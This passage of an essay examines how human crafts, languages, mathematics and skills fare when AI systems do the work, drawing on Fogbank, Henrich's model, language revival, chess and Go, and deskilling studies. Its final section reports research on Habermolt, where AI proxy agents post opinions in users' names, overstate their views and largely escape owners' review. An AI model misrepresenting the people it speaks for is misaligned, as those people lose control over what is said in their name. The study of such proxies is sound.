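The NNSA did manage to make Fogbank again. It maintained that the new material was "as good as, if not better than, the original product", in a statement that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published. A commentator there argued that bad management had caused at least as much of the trouble as lost skill, and GAO's findings support this. The new plant opened about a year late, which is almost exactly as long as the whole program was delayed, and the agency had interrupted work at the pilot facility, where its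 staff could have practiced.

Fogbank therefore counts against the idea that a lapsed skill is gone for good. Anyone who only cared about having working warheads lost some money and time. But the NNSA had some records, a pilot plant, and a precise standard for judging whether a batch was good enough. People reviving a tradition often have no such standard. Archaeologists have taught themselves to make Paleolithic-style stone tools, but as MacKenzie and Spinardi point out, nobody can be sure that they strike the stone as the original toolmakers did. This kind of uncertainty doesn't matter to someone who only wants a sharp blade, but it does matter to villagers who want to build boats the way their grandparents did.

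### How many practitioners a skill needs

A skill can also fade while people are still practicing it. In the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's model (*Demography and Cultural Evolution*, 2004), whether a skill fades depends on how many people learn from one another.

Each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse, because they misunderstand some of what they see, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its peak lies *α* below the skill of the person they copied, so *α* is large for skills that are hard to imitate. Its spread is *β*, which is large when learners interpret what they see in very different ways.

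In a curve of this shape, the average learner is 0.577*β* above the peak. The best of *N* learners is, on average, a further *β* ln *N* above the average learner, because a larger group contains more lucky results. The next generation copies that best learner. Average skill, *z*, therefore changes in each generation by

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term is what copying loses, and the second is what people gain by choosing the best person to copy. The two balance when the number of learners is

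*N*\* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

Above this critical number, skill grows from one generation to the next. Below it, skill decays.

Suppose that *β* is 1 and that a hard skill, such as building a seagoing boat, has an *α* of 8. The critical number of learners is about 1,674. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by 0.87 per generation, and with 800 it falls by 0.74. An easy skill with an *α* of 3 needs only about 12 learners.

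| Number of learners | Change per generation, easy skill (*α* = 3) | Change per generation, hard skill (*α* = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.12 | −5.12 |
| 800 | +4.26 | −0.74 |
| 4,000 | +5.87 | +0.87 |

The same fall in group size can ruin a hard skill while an easy one keeps improving. Each increase of 1 in *α*/*β* multiplies the critical number by about 2.7, so the hardest skills need very large groups.

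In many crafts, children learn mainly from their parents rather than from the best practitioner. Henrich found that this slows the change but doesn't affect the critical number. If people copy the best practitioner a fifth of the time and their parents the rest of the time, the 800 learners lose 0.15 per generation instead of 0.74. This version assumes that children who copy their parents become about as skilled as their parents, on average, which seems optimistic for difficult skills.

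Nobody can yet use the formula to calculate how many boatbuilders a village needs, because the values of *α* and *β* in the example are only illustrations. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate them by experiment. Still, the model gives a reason to worry about practices that survive on a small scale. If AI systems took over most boatbuilding and a handful of enthusiasts carried on, an observer might conclude that the craft was safe even though each generation built slightly worse boats than the one before.

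### The argument about Tasmania

Henrich's main evidence came from Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. People across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. Henrich started with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at that time, left out children and older people, allowed for men and women doing different work, and calculated that about 800 people were learning any one skill.

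Archaeologists have found bone tools in Tasmania that are at least 18,000 years old. At a site called Rocky Cape, they found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanish from the record about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones disappear at about the same time. Tasmanians probably used some of the bone tools to sew warm clothing, and Europeans later saw people wearing only loose wallaby skins, with grease or ochre on their bodies. Yet stone tools became smaller and finer. The model predicts this pattern if stone tools were easier to copy than nets or sewn clothes.

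Some archaeologists think that Tasmanians gave these things up for good reasons. Perhaps seals and seabirds made fishing a waste of effort, and perhaps grease kept people warmer than clothes did. Another suggestion is that they never fished much and the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals they had butchered. Henrich replied by comparing the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place and also hunted seals and birds. The Ona and Yahgan fished with nets and barbed spears, sewed capes and leggings, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. They also outnumbered the Tasmanians by at least two to one. Henrich added that the argument would hold even if Tasmanians had never fished, because the other missing tools would still need explaining.

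The broader claim about population is also disputed. *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) argues that the environment explains the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size does. If this is right, a village of 500 people would not necessarily lose boatbuilding just because it was small. But a craft still needs someone who can practice it, and a small group can lose all of those people at once.

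### What the Polar Inuit got back

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland numbered perhaps 200 in the mid-nineteenth century. They had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (pronged fishing spears), although earlier people in the region had used all three. The usual explanation is that an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make them. The survivors lived beside a sea full of animals they could have hunted from kayaks, but they did not work out how to build any.

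In the 1860s, a party of Inuit from Baffin Island reached the Polar Inuit after a long migration and taught them to make the tools they had lost. The Polar Inuit were soon using these tools again, but the kayaks they built resembled the broad ones of Baffin Island more than the slender ones of west Greenland.

This case suggests that a community may be unable to recover a skill on its own, even when it badly needs to. But it may recover the skill quickly and easily if another group still has it, though it will probably get that group's version. The Polar Inuit were lucky that their relatives on Baffin Island had not given up kayaks at the same time. If every society handed the same work to AI systems during an accumulation period, no group would still have the skill unless some communities deliberately kept working by hand.

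### How languages fall silent

A language can die while its speakers are still alive if parents speak another one to their children. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) compared 6,511 spoken languages on 51 measures, including population, laws, schooling and the environment, to look for causes of endangerment. Contact with other languages did not by itself predict decline. Languages were more endangered where there were more roads, perhaps because roads make it easier to move away, and where people had spent more years in school. The comparison cannot prove that schools cause the loss, but it fits the many cases in which schools taught only the national language and punished children for speaking their own.

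*What is the future of the world's linguistic diversity?* projects future language losses from the ages of speakers and the rate at which new roads are appearing. Bromham and colleagues estimated that, without intervention, language loss could triple within 40 years, and the world would lose at least one language a month. More than 1,500 languages could no longer be spoken by the end of the century, an average loss of about 19 a year.

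Many of these languages still have fluent speakers, so communities could keep them going, as Bromham told Language Magazine (2022). How much a thirty-year wait would matter depends on how old those speakers are. If ten-year-olds in the fishing village speak its language now, they will be 40 when the wait ends and can teach their own children in the meantime. If the youngest fluent speaker is 60, she will be 90 or dead. Money that arrives then could still do a great deal in the first case, but in the second there might be no fluent speakers left to pay.

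An accumulation period could also help some languages survive. Parents often give up a language because they think another will get their children better jobs. If AI systems provided a village's income, this reason would weaken, and people would have more time to talk to their grandparents. But children who spent much of the day talking to an AI system in English would have less reason to learn the village language. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

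### Two languages that came back

Hebrew is the most successfully revived language. People had stopped using it in everyday conversation by about the third or fourth century, but Jews went on praying, studying and writing in it for well over a thousand years. In 1881 Eliezer Ben-Yehuda moved to Jerusalem and resolved to speak only Hebrew at home, so his son became the first native speaker in modern times. Schools began to teach in Hebrew, and immigrants who shared no other language used it with one another. Millions of people now speak it as their first language.

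When Hebrew was revived as a spoken language, very little information about it had been lost, and people could still read and write it. The revivers had to recover ordinary speech, which required thousands of new words, including one for ice cream. They also brought habits from the languages they already spoke, such as Yiddish and Russian. Modern Hebrew therefore differs from the ancient language in its pronunciation and much of its grammar, and some linguists regard it as partly a new language. Its success contributed to the loss of other languages, as many families in Israel stopped speaking Yiddish, Ladino or Arabic to their children.

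Myaamia, the language of the Miami people of the American Midwest, lost its last fluent speakers around the middle of the twentieth century. The US government had forced many of the Miami from Indiana to Kansas in 1846, and later to what is now Oklahoma. In the late 1980s the linguist David Costa began to reconstruct the language from three centuries of documents, starting with dictionaries that French missionaries had compiled. The missionaries had not marked which vowels were long, so Costa had to work this out from later records and related languages.

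Daryl Baldwin, a citizen of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, learned the language from these materials and, with his wife Karen, brought up their children to speak it. The tribe and Miami University in Ohio now run a center that teaches it and studies its records. Members of the tribe use it in greetings, games and ceremonies, and some speak it at home. They object to the word "extinct" and prefer to say that the language was sleeping.

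The revived language is worth a great deal to its learners, and they couldn't have recovered any of it without the documents. But the documents preserve only what somebody thought to write down. Learners have no elder who grew up with the language to tell them that a sentence is correct but sounds odd, or how people used to tease each other in it. Where the records have gaps, learners have to borrow from related languages or decide for themselves. Those decisions are a form of authorship, and some people might value a language more because they helped rebuild it.

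The Miami also show that a community can survive a break in one of its practices. They remained a people with their own government and families throughout the decades when nobody spoke Myaamia fluently, and this is largely why the language could be revived. A village that stopped building boats would be in a similar position if it continued to govern itself, but not if its people had scattered, even with better records.

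### Extinct crafts and living craftspeople

Crafts can come back too, especially soon after they lapse. The charity Heritage Crafts publishes a Red List of crafts at risk in the United Kingdom. Its first edition, in 2017, classed four as extinct, including the making of traditional sieves and riddles, which are coarse sieves for soil or grain. The last full-time maker had retired several years earlier. After the list drew attention to the loss, newcomers took up the work, and in 2019 Heritage Crafts reclassified the craft as critically endangered.

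This was a short gap in a fairly simple craft, so it is weak evidence of what would happen after a century. A craft can also be listed as extinct while people in other countries still practise it. Making hand-stitched cricket balls was another of the four, but people in India and Pakistan still stitch them, and somebody from Britain could go there to learn. A craft is much harder to recover when it has disappeared everywhere.

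The NNSA could spend millions on Fogbank because it needed the material, but most endangered crafts depend on what their makers can earn. A person learning to make sieves by hand has to sell them in competition with factory-made ones, and an experienced maker who stops to teach an apprentice loses income. Future wealth could easily pay both of them, but the money would help most while the experienced maker is still alive. The sums are small enough that a secure-first plan could include them at the start.

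### What AI systems could keep

AI has already made archives far more useful. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, has accumulated millions of documents since the 1940s, and its staff calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalog them. The laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot that searches more than two million of these documents. Language models summarize each document and pick out its keywords, and a map of weapons-related concepts links documents on the same subject. Terrier answers researchers' questions with results from relevant documents, and they can then ask more specific ones. Jennifer Roos, the project's technical lead, says the tool is needed because "most of the people who created that information are no longer here."

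Good records help even without AI. Workers at the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado documented in detail how they made thousands of plutonium cores for warheads, and Los Alamos now uses those records to help make new cores. The NNSA would have found it easier to re-create Fogbank if it had kept records as detailed. An AI system might also connect facts that no single reader would, such as an impurity in one set of records and a change of supplier in another.

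But Terrier can find only what somebody recorded. Jason Kritter, who leads the division responsible for the laboratory's weapons data, still stresses mentorship, because some lessons "can't be found in manuals or databases." MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees said much the same thing thirty years earlier.

Video and sensors could record more than writing does. For a year, a boatbuilder could wear cameras and gloves that measured the pressure of each finger, and talk through every decision. In Henrich's model, skill decays because each generation copies the best survivor of the last, so the losses add up. If every generation could study the same recording of the best builder who ever lived, each would still lose something in the copying, but the next would start again from the original level.

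A recording cannot watch the learner, so it probably conveys less than a teacher who sees that the woodworking plane is at the wrong angle and moves the learner's hand. An AI tutor with a camera might make up some of the difference. For a language, it could hold conversations and correct a child's grammar at any hour. The Miami would have had to train such a tutor on missionary dictionaries, and it would have had to guess at everything they leave out. A village that still has fluent speakers could give it thousands of hours of real conversation, including jokes and quarrels. Recording now is therefore worth much more than recording later, and it costs little whether or not anyone adopts a secure-first plan.

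An AI system with a robot body could go further and keep practicing the craft itself. It might build a boat every year of the accumulation period, then teach the villagers when they were ready, much as the visitors from Baffin Island taught the Polar Inuit. The skill would never lapse, and the villagers might later use their resources to recover all of it. But a robot with stronger or steadier hands might gradually find methods that suited it and that no person could follow. The villagers could ask it to keep to human methods, but it would then preserve the craft as it stood when the wait began. If the builders had kept working, they would have changed the craft over those thirty years in ways that nobody could work out afterward.

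The same is true of a language model that speaks the village language perfectly. It could pass on the vocabulary of 2026 indefinitely or invent new slang, but that slang would not be what the village's teenagers would have come up with.

Villagers who want an unbroken line of boat builders would need only a few people to maintain it through a thirty-year wait. A builder who was 25 when AI systems took over would be 55 when people wanted the work back, and could still train several apprentices if she had kept building. After a hundred years she would be dead, and the village would depend on people she had taught, or on people they had taught. It would have to pay a few builders in every generation to make boats that machines could make better, and persuade young people to spend ten years learning from them.

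## What happens to human practice when machines do better

For a generation, chess players have been willing to spend ten years learning something that machines already do better. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on a phone can now beat anybody. Yet the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Some of those accounts are idle or duplicates, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many newcomers. Strong machines may have contributed little to this growth, but they clearly did not prevent it.

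### Chess and Go

Audiences have also stayed with human players. Chess programs have their own championships, where the play is far better, but far fewer people watch them than watch Magnus Carlsen. Spectators of human games usually see a program's evaluation on the screen, so they often know about a blunder before the player does.

Human play has also improved. In 2021 the chess site Lichess published an analysis of the mistakes in every world championship match, and the recent matches were the most accurate. This is partly because professionals now work out their opening moves with programs beforehand and memorize them.

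Go provides stronger evidence. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used an AI program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Players' decisions clearly improved after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also tried more moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and these new moves were better than earlier novelties.

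Lee himself retired in 2019, aged 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated." He had learned Go as an art that two people make together, and he doubted that much of the art was left. His years of quarreling with Korea's Go association were another reason. Ke Jie of China, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, kept competing. Players who mainly want to beat other people can carry on much as before, but those who want to find the best moves anyone has ever found have lost that chance.

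Chess and Go have two protections that most work lacks. Organizers forbid players to consult programs during a game, and they put a lot of effort into catching cheats. Each game also starts afresh, so a program's past games take nothing from two people playing a new one. But once an AI system has solved an open problem in mathematics, nobody else can be the first to solve it.

### Mathematics in 2026

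The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked since about 2009 on the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof. Her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), writes in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that she then spent weeks doing almost nothing but trying to understand it. She also gave lectures to explain it to her colleagues.

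The proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6. Its model had tried about 4,000 open problems and used roughly three hours of computing on each one it solved. In September another OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI then proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that left P versus NP, a question about whether certain searches can be fast, as the biggest open problem in mathematics. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP conjecture.

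Many of these proofs come with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so people can know that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. Its main construction struck her as "alien craziness", though she thought people had a lot to learn from it.

Mathematicians rarely had to ask whether they wanted the answer or the understanding, because they usually got both together. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) lists several goals of mathematics, including solving problems, building theories, training students and sustaining a community. Solving a hard problem used to advance most of these goals at once. The solver invented a technique, others gathered to study it, students learned it, and it eventually went into a textbook. Mathematicians could therefore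 use solved problems to measure progress on their other goals. Tao expects this measure to fail now that AI companies are pursuing solved problems directly.

Tao breaks problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, persuading other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI has made the first two much faster, but the last two depend on other people's attention, so proofs can pile up before reaching them. Tao considers the final stage the most valuable and the hardest to automate, partly because it requires wide agreement on which version of a result belongs in the textbooks.

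When a human author struggles with a step in a proof, the reader can often tell from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and slows down there. Tao calls this natural friction and thinks it passes on some of a field's tacit knowledge. An AI system that polishes every step equally removes these signals, which makes the proof harder to learn from even though it is easier to read.

### What mathematicians think is left

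In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's highest honor, wrote that solving problems is only a means to "conceptual understanding and insight". They feared that a flood of true-or-false answers would disrupt how mathematicians pass ideas to one another. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, explains his decision in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those, including himself, who seek understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. The second group has lost more this year. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture gives people who wanted to understand it something to study,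 but it leaves those who wanted to prove it themselves in much the same position as Lee Sedol.

Other mathematicians dispute how much of a change this is. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that people's idea of understanding has changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major result of twentieth-century algebra, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. A group of people might understand an AI's proof in the same collective way. But the people who wrote the classification proof each understood their own part, while nobody starts out understanding any part of an AI's proof.

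Understanding may also remain useful. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack it cannot work out what they need to know, so they cannot simply send questions to a machine and collect the answers. Lance Fortnow is less sure. In a dialogue on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with William Gasarch, he explains that people read proofs mostly to learn techniques for proving something else. If an AI system can prove the next result from the old proof, that reason disappears. Gasarch answers that he would still read proofs for his own enlightenment, as he reads history. However, a university may not be willing to pay for people to read proofs for that reason alone.

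In a guest post on Aaronson's blog, Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra expect people to concentrate on definitions, questions and theories. They imagine a machine in 1965 that could tell whether any given computational problem has a fast solution. People would still have wanted to know why some problems do and others don't, and they would have invented much of the same theory to find out. The three propose that conferences create a track for short papers judged only on their ideas, with Lean certificates in place of written proofs.

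This division of labor may not last. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, expects that AI will soon be at least as creative as the most creative mathematician alive. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, predicted that within a few years AI would also be superhuman at proposing conjectures and definitions.

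*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) argues that most theorems have no direct practical use and matter because people decide that they do. This would remain true however capable AI became. A machine might propose better questions than any person, but it cannot settle what people find worthwhile. If alchemists learned to make gold, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating for lowering its price the same day. Mathematicians may likewise change what they reward now that proofs are easy to produce.

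Braverman is right that no advance in AI could refute this argument, but it supports a smaller role for people than it may seem to. A few hundred people could decide which mathematics is interesting while machines did the rest, much as a few critics help decide which films are interesting. Braverman replies that a community can judge credibly only if plenty of its members do the work themselves. That is plausible, since people who have never struggled with a proof may not know which ideas deserve admiration. But nobody has tested it.

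Another possible response is to want less credit. Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026) suggest in *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* that AI is so unsettling partly because mathematicians have come to judge their work by the results they produce and the ability they display. Someone who never needed to be first would lose much less. Mathematicians could learn to want less credit, but this would be hard in a profession that has given out jobs based on who proved results first.

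### Judging people by what they understand

Universities and conferences used to treat a hard theorem as proof of its author's ability. *Explaining the New Policies* describes how STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded now that people can generate a paper without understanding it. For the 2027 meeting, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Everyone, including reviewers, may use AI if they disclose it.

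The organizers had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time. STOC's public list has 1,665. Part of the increase may come from people who know the field well and now work faster. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the merits of the theorem.

Hiring committees may also change how they judge candidates. In "How Will We Judge?", a November post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow recommended guidelines from a group of theory faculty. Under these guidelines, departments would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and any number of earlier ones. They would also test the candidate's understanding more thoroughly, perhaps with a blackboard talk.

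Like the ban on programs in chess, these rules make people perform without help. Some mathematicians want to go further. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the mathematician Weinreich that departments reserve some jobs for people who avoid AI and give more credit to AI-free papers. But the post also notes that it is unclear whether an AI-free paper could cite a theorem that AI had proved, a difficulty that chess players never face.

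Mathematicians also cannot keep AI away from the problems. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release and complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson replied that anyone may solve open problems, and that leaving them unsolved to protect mathematicians' enjoyment or careers would not serve the public. Mathematicians are in the same position as Korsgaard's ambitious scholar, who has no good reason to stop a rival from writing the better book.

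### Who still wants to join

Chess shows that a pastime can still attract newcomers when machines do better, but a child can enjoy chess within an hour, while research mathematics takes about ten years to learn. *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a message that a young reader sent in February, before the largest results. The reader wrote that a career in mathematics or physics would be fulfilling but that AI might soon make researchers useless. By autumn, Aaronson no longer knew what to tell graduate students about their careers. Leading mathematicians are moving too. Coda Story reported that a few hours after receiving his medal, Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI.

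These are anecdotes, and the job market has not collapsed. In November Fortnow saw quite a few computer science departments advertising several posts, and he expected the strongest theory students to find good jobs. Undergraduate enrollment in computer science is falling, but he linked this to the poor job market for graduates generally. If fewer people start doctorates in 2027, the number of trained researchers would not be affected for about five years.

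American universities employ roughly 8,000 research mathematicians, by Braverman's count. The standard classification divides the subject into 63 areas, which gives an average of about 127 mathematicians per area. They also learn from colleagues abroad, but an unfashionable specialty could run short of teachers if few people enter it for a generation or two.

### Skills that fade, and skills that never form

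Practitioners who stay may also become less skilled if they work with AI every day. The best-known measurement comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those they performed without it in the three months after.

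Before they started using AI, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, when they worked without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less attentive when they work without them.

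There is reason to doubt this result because the clinics did not randomly decide which doctors would get the AI, and there was no comparison group that never used it. The clinics also carried out far more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. In that period they found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. The difference could be due to chance, but it is weak evidence that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. Nobody followed the doctors long enough to learn whether their performance would recover.

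*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports an experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin carried out for Anthropic. They randomly divided 52 mostly junior programmers into two groups and asked them to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. One group had an AI assistant that could write the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others 67%. The assistant's users had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

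Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how the programmers used the assistant. Those who had it write everything generally scored below 40%. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood, scored 65% or more. The groups were small, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the more curious ones might have done better anyway. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a year later.

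Go players improved by studying with machines, while these programmers learned less. A likely reason is that Go professionals know they will have to play the next game alone. Someone who will always have the assistant has much less reason to learn. If this is right, residents could use AI systems to prepare for a town meeting without getting worse at governing, as long as they still had to argue and vote for themselves.

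### Whether audiences pay for human work

A practice can also survive because other people will pay for it, but audiences often cannot recognize human work. When the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos played music to 9,000 people in eight countries in 2025, 97% failed to tell fully AI-generated songs from human ones. Deezer reported at the time that AI-generated tracks made up about a third of the songs it received each day but only about half a percent of plays. Most new songs by unknown musicians also find few listeners, so this low share does not show that people were avoiding AI music.

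Even expert readers can prefer AI writing to the work of trained writers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked graduates of leading writing programs and AI models to imitate 50 well-known authors. Judges compared short passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert judges strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, at a typical cost of $81, both experts and ordinary readers preferred the AI passages. The study did not test whole novels, which require much more than good short passages.

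People care whether a human or a machine wrote something when they know, but they may not act on it. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College (2025) gave more than 650 Americans the first half of a story written by an AI model. They told half the readers that AI had written it and the other half that a human had. Those who knew about the AI rated the story as less authentic and more predictable, yet both groups were willing to give up about the same amount of money or effort to read the ending. Almost 40% said afterward that they would have paid less for a story by AI. A single story in an experiment costs very little, so the result might differ for a painting that somebody intends to live with.

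Human work probably sells best where buyers care who made it and can find out. Concertgoers, for example, can see the pianist. Someone who needs background music for an advertisement has no reason to check, and the musicians who used to support themselves with such jobs while learning their craft will need another source of income. Mathematicians have even less to sell. Aaronson expects at most a tiny market for "certified organic theorems."

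### What a pastime keeps

Chess, music and boatbuilding can survive as pastimes, because people enjoy them soon after starting, share them with friends and can agree not to use machines. Research mathematics, long professional apprenticeships and routine commercial art are more likely to lose recruits. People put up with years of difficult training partly because they expect somebody to need them afterward.

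Gowers's account of his childhood shows that much of the value of doing mathematics can survive even when the work is neither needed nor new. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes, unaware that Leonhard Euler had settled that case more than two hundred years earlier. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and he understood the subject far better when he met it later at school. A child could do the same today, provided they spent time on the problem before asking an AI system for the answer.

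Aaronson expects to prove theorems only for enjoyment or edification from now on, not because anybody needs them. He can imagine mathematics becoming a recreation like chess, but he isn't ready to accept that, partly because he worries that AI systems may be misaligned and wants people to keep understanding what those systems produce. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, he concedes that something would be lost if AI did all such work. He adds that most people already find meaning in family, community, art and food, and that the few people whose discoveries the world needs should perhaps get over themselves.

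That is fair to people whose work was a calling, but it doesn't cover everything people value in a practice. In the fishing village, a hobbyist who learns from an older builder and launches a sound boat has continued the tradition, even if nobody will ever fish from it. Mathematicians who meet for pleasure can keep the understanding and the company, though they lose the chance to be first and perhaps the power to direct the subject. The town meeting would keep very little of its value if the administrator had already decided where the road would go, because the residents could only debate the decision.

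## AI representatives in use

A resident who cannot attend a town meeting might send an AI representative to present her views before the decision. Developers have begun to build such proxies for online debates, shareholder votes and cryptocurrency networks. A proxy can misstate its owner's views, or the owner can stop monitoring what it does. A better AI model might reduce misstatements but also give owners less reason to check.

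### How Habermolt works

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate political, social and ethical questions for their users. An agent first interviews its user in a casual chat and saves what it learns in a text file that serves as its memory. The user sets how often the agent becomes active. Each time, it looks through the open debates, joins those where it judges that it knows its user well enough, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences in the user's name. The user may not know that the debate exists. Users can also send their agent to a particular debate, in which case it first interviews them about the topic.

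The agents next look for a position they can share. Any agent may propose a statement, and every agent ranks all the statements in the order it predicts its user would prefer. A voting rule called the Schulze method then compares the statements two at a time, and a statement that beats all the others wins. If 17 agents prefer A to B by 12 to 5, B to C by 11 to 6, and C to A by 9 to 8, every statement loses once. The method then in effect disregards the narrowest result, C's victory over A, and A wins.

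Debates have no fixed end. When an agent adds a statement, the site recalculates the winner, placing the new statement in the middle of every other agent's ranking until that agent reconsiders. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. A weekly email shows each user the recent action by their agent that another AI model rated most likely to misrepresent them.

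By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 debates, in which 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions, or about 15 each.

### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues could not measure accuracy directly because they did not ask users to write their own opinions for comparison. Instead, they measured how similar the opinions in a debate were to one another, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. If agents express their users' particular views, the opinions should differ about as much as the users do.

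Opinions that agents wrote unprompted had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase, although nearly all of these agents had a substantial memory. Agents with longer memories wrote slightly less distinctive opinions. The agents that some users brought themselves probably ran on a wider range of AI models, but their opinions had an average similarity of 0.747. The opinions may have reflected what language models tend to write about a topic rather than what the agents knew about their users.

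This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who complete one may hold more unusual views than those who don't. Users of a site like Habermolt may also agree with one another more than members of the public do.

The few corrections users made show more clearly what goes wrong. Some users toned down overly strong claims, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". Others added a consideration their agent had left out, or asked for simpler language. One user objected to an argument for world government by citing the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the historical point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up. The site tells agents to open with a clear claim and never hedge, which may be why some overstated their users' views.

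Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, found a similar tendency when comparing people's answers with their agents'. Twelve British residents helped design agents to represent them on household energy. They completed a survey, corrected the description that an AI model wrote from it, and tested the resulting agent. Most came to feel that it represented them well, and some thought it expressed their preferences better than they could. Each person and each agent then answered questions about five new situations, such as when to charge an electric car. How closely the answers matched varied, and the agents' answers were more like one another, more decisive and more abstract than the people's.

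Fell concludes that helping to design an agent can make people trust it more than it deserves. Twelve people are too few to show how common this is. Most people have no settled views on energy tariffs, so an agent may partly create the preference it is supposed to report. Residents who have argued about the same road for years might more easily notice when an agent misstates their views.

### Owners who don't look

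Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt, only 8 had revised one. Low and colleagues conclude that users barely use their power to correct their agents. Some of the other 83 may have read everything and been satisfied, but the site cannot distinguish them from people who never looked.

The weekly email covers a single action, so an owner who relies on it will soon be unaware of much of what an agent does if the agent joins several debates a week. Correcting the agent usually updates its memory for future debates, but the same mistake remains in debates it has already joined, and the owner has to find and fix each instance. This takes more work as the agent does more.

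Researchers could measure the two failures separately. They could estimate how often agents misstate their owners' opinions by asking a random sample of owners to write down their opinion before seeing the agent's version. They could test how closely owners pay attention by inserting a few wrong opinions, with the owners' general consent, and counting how many the owners catch.

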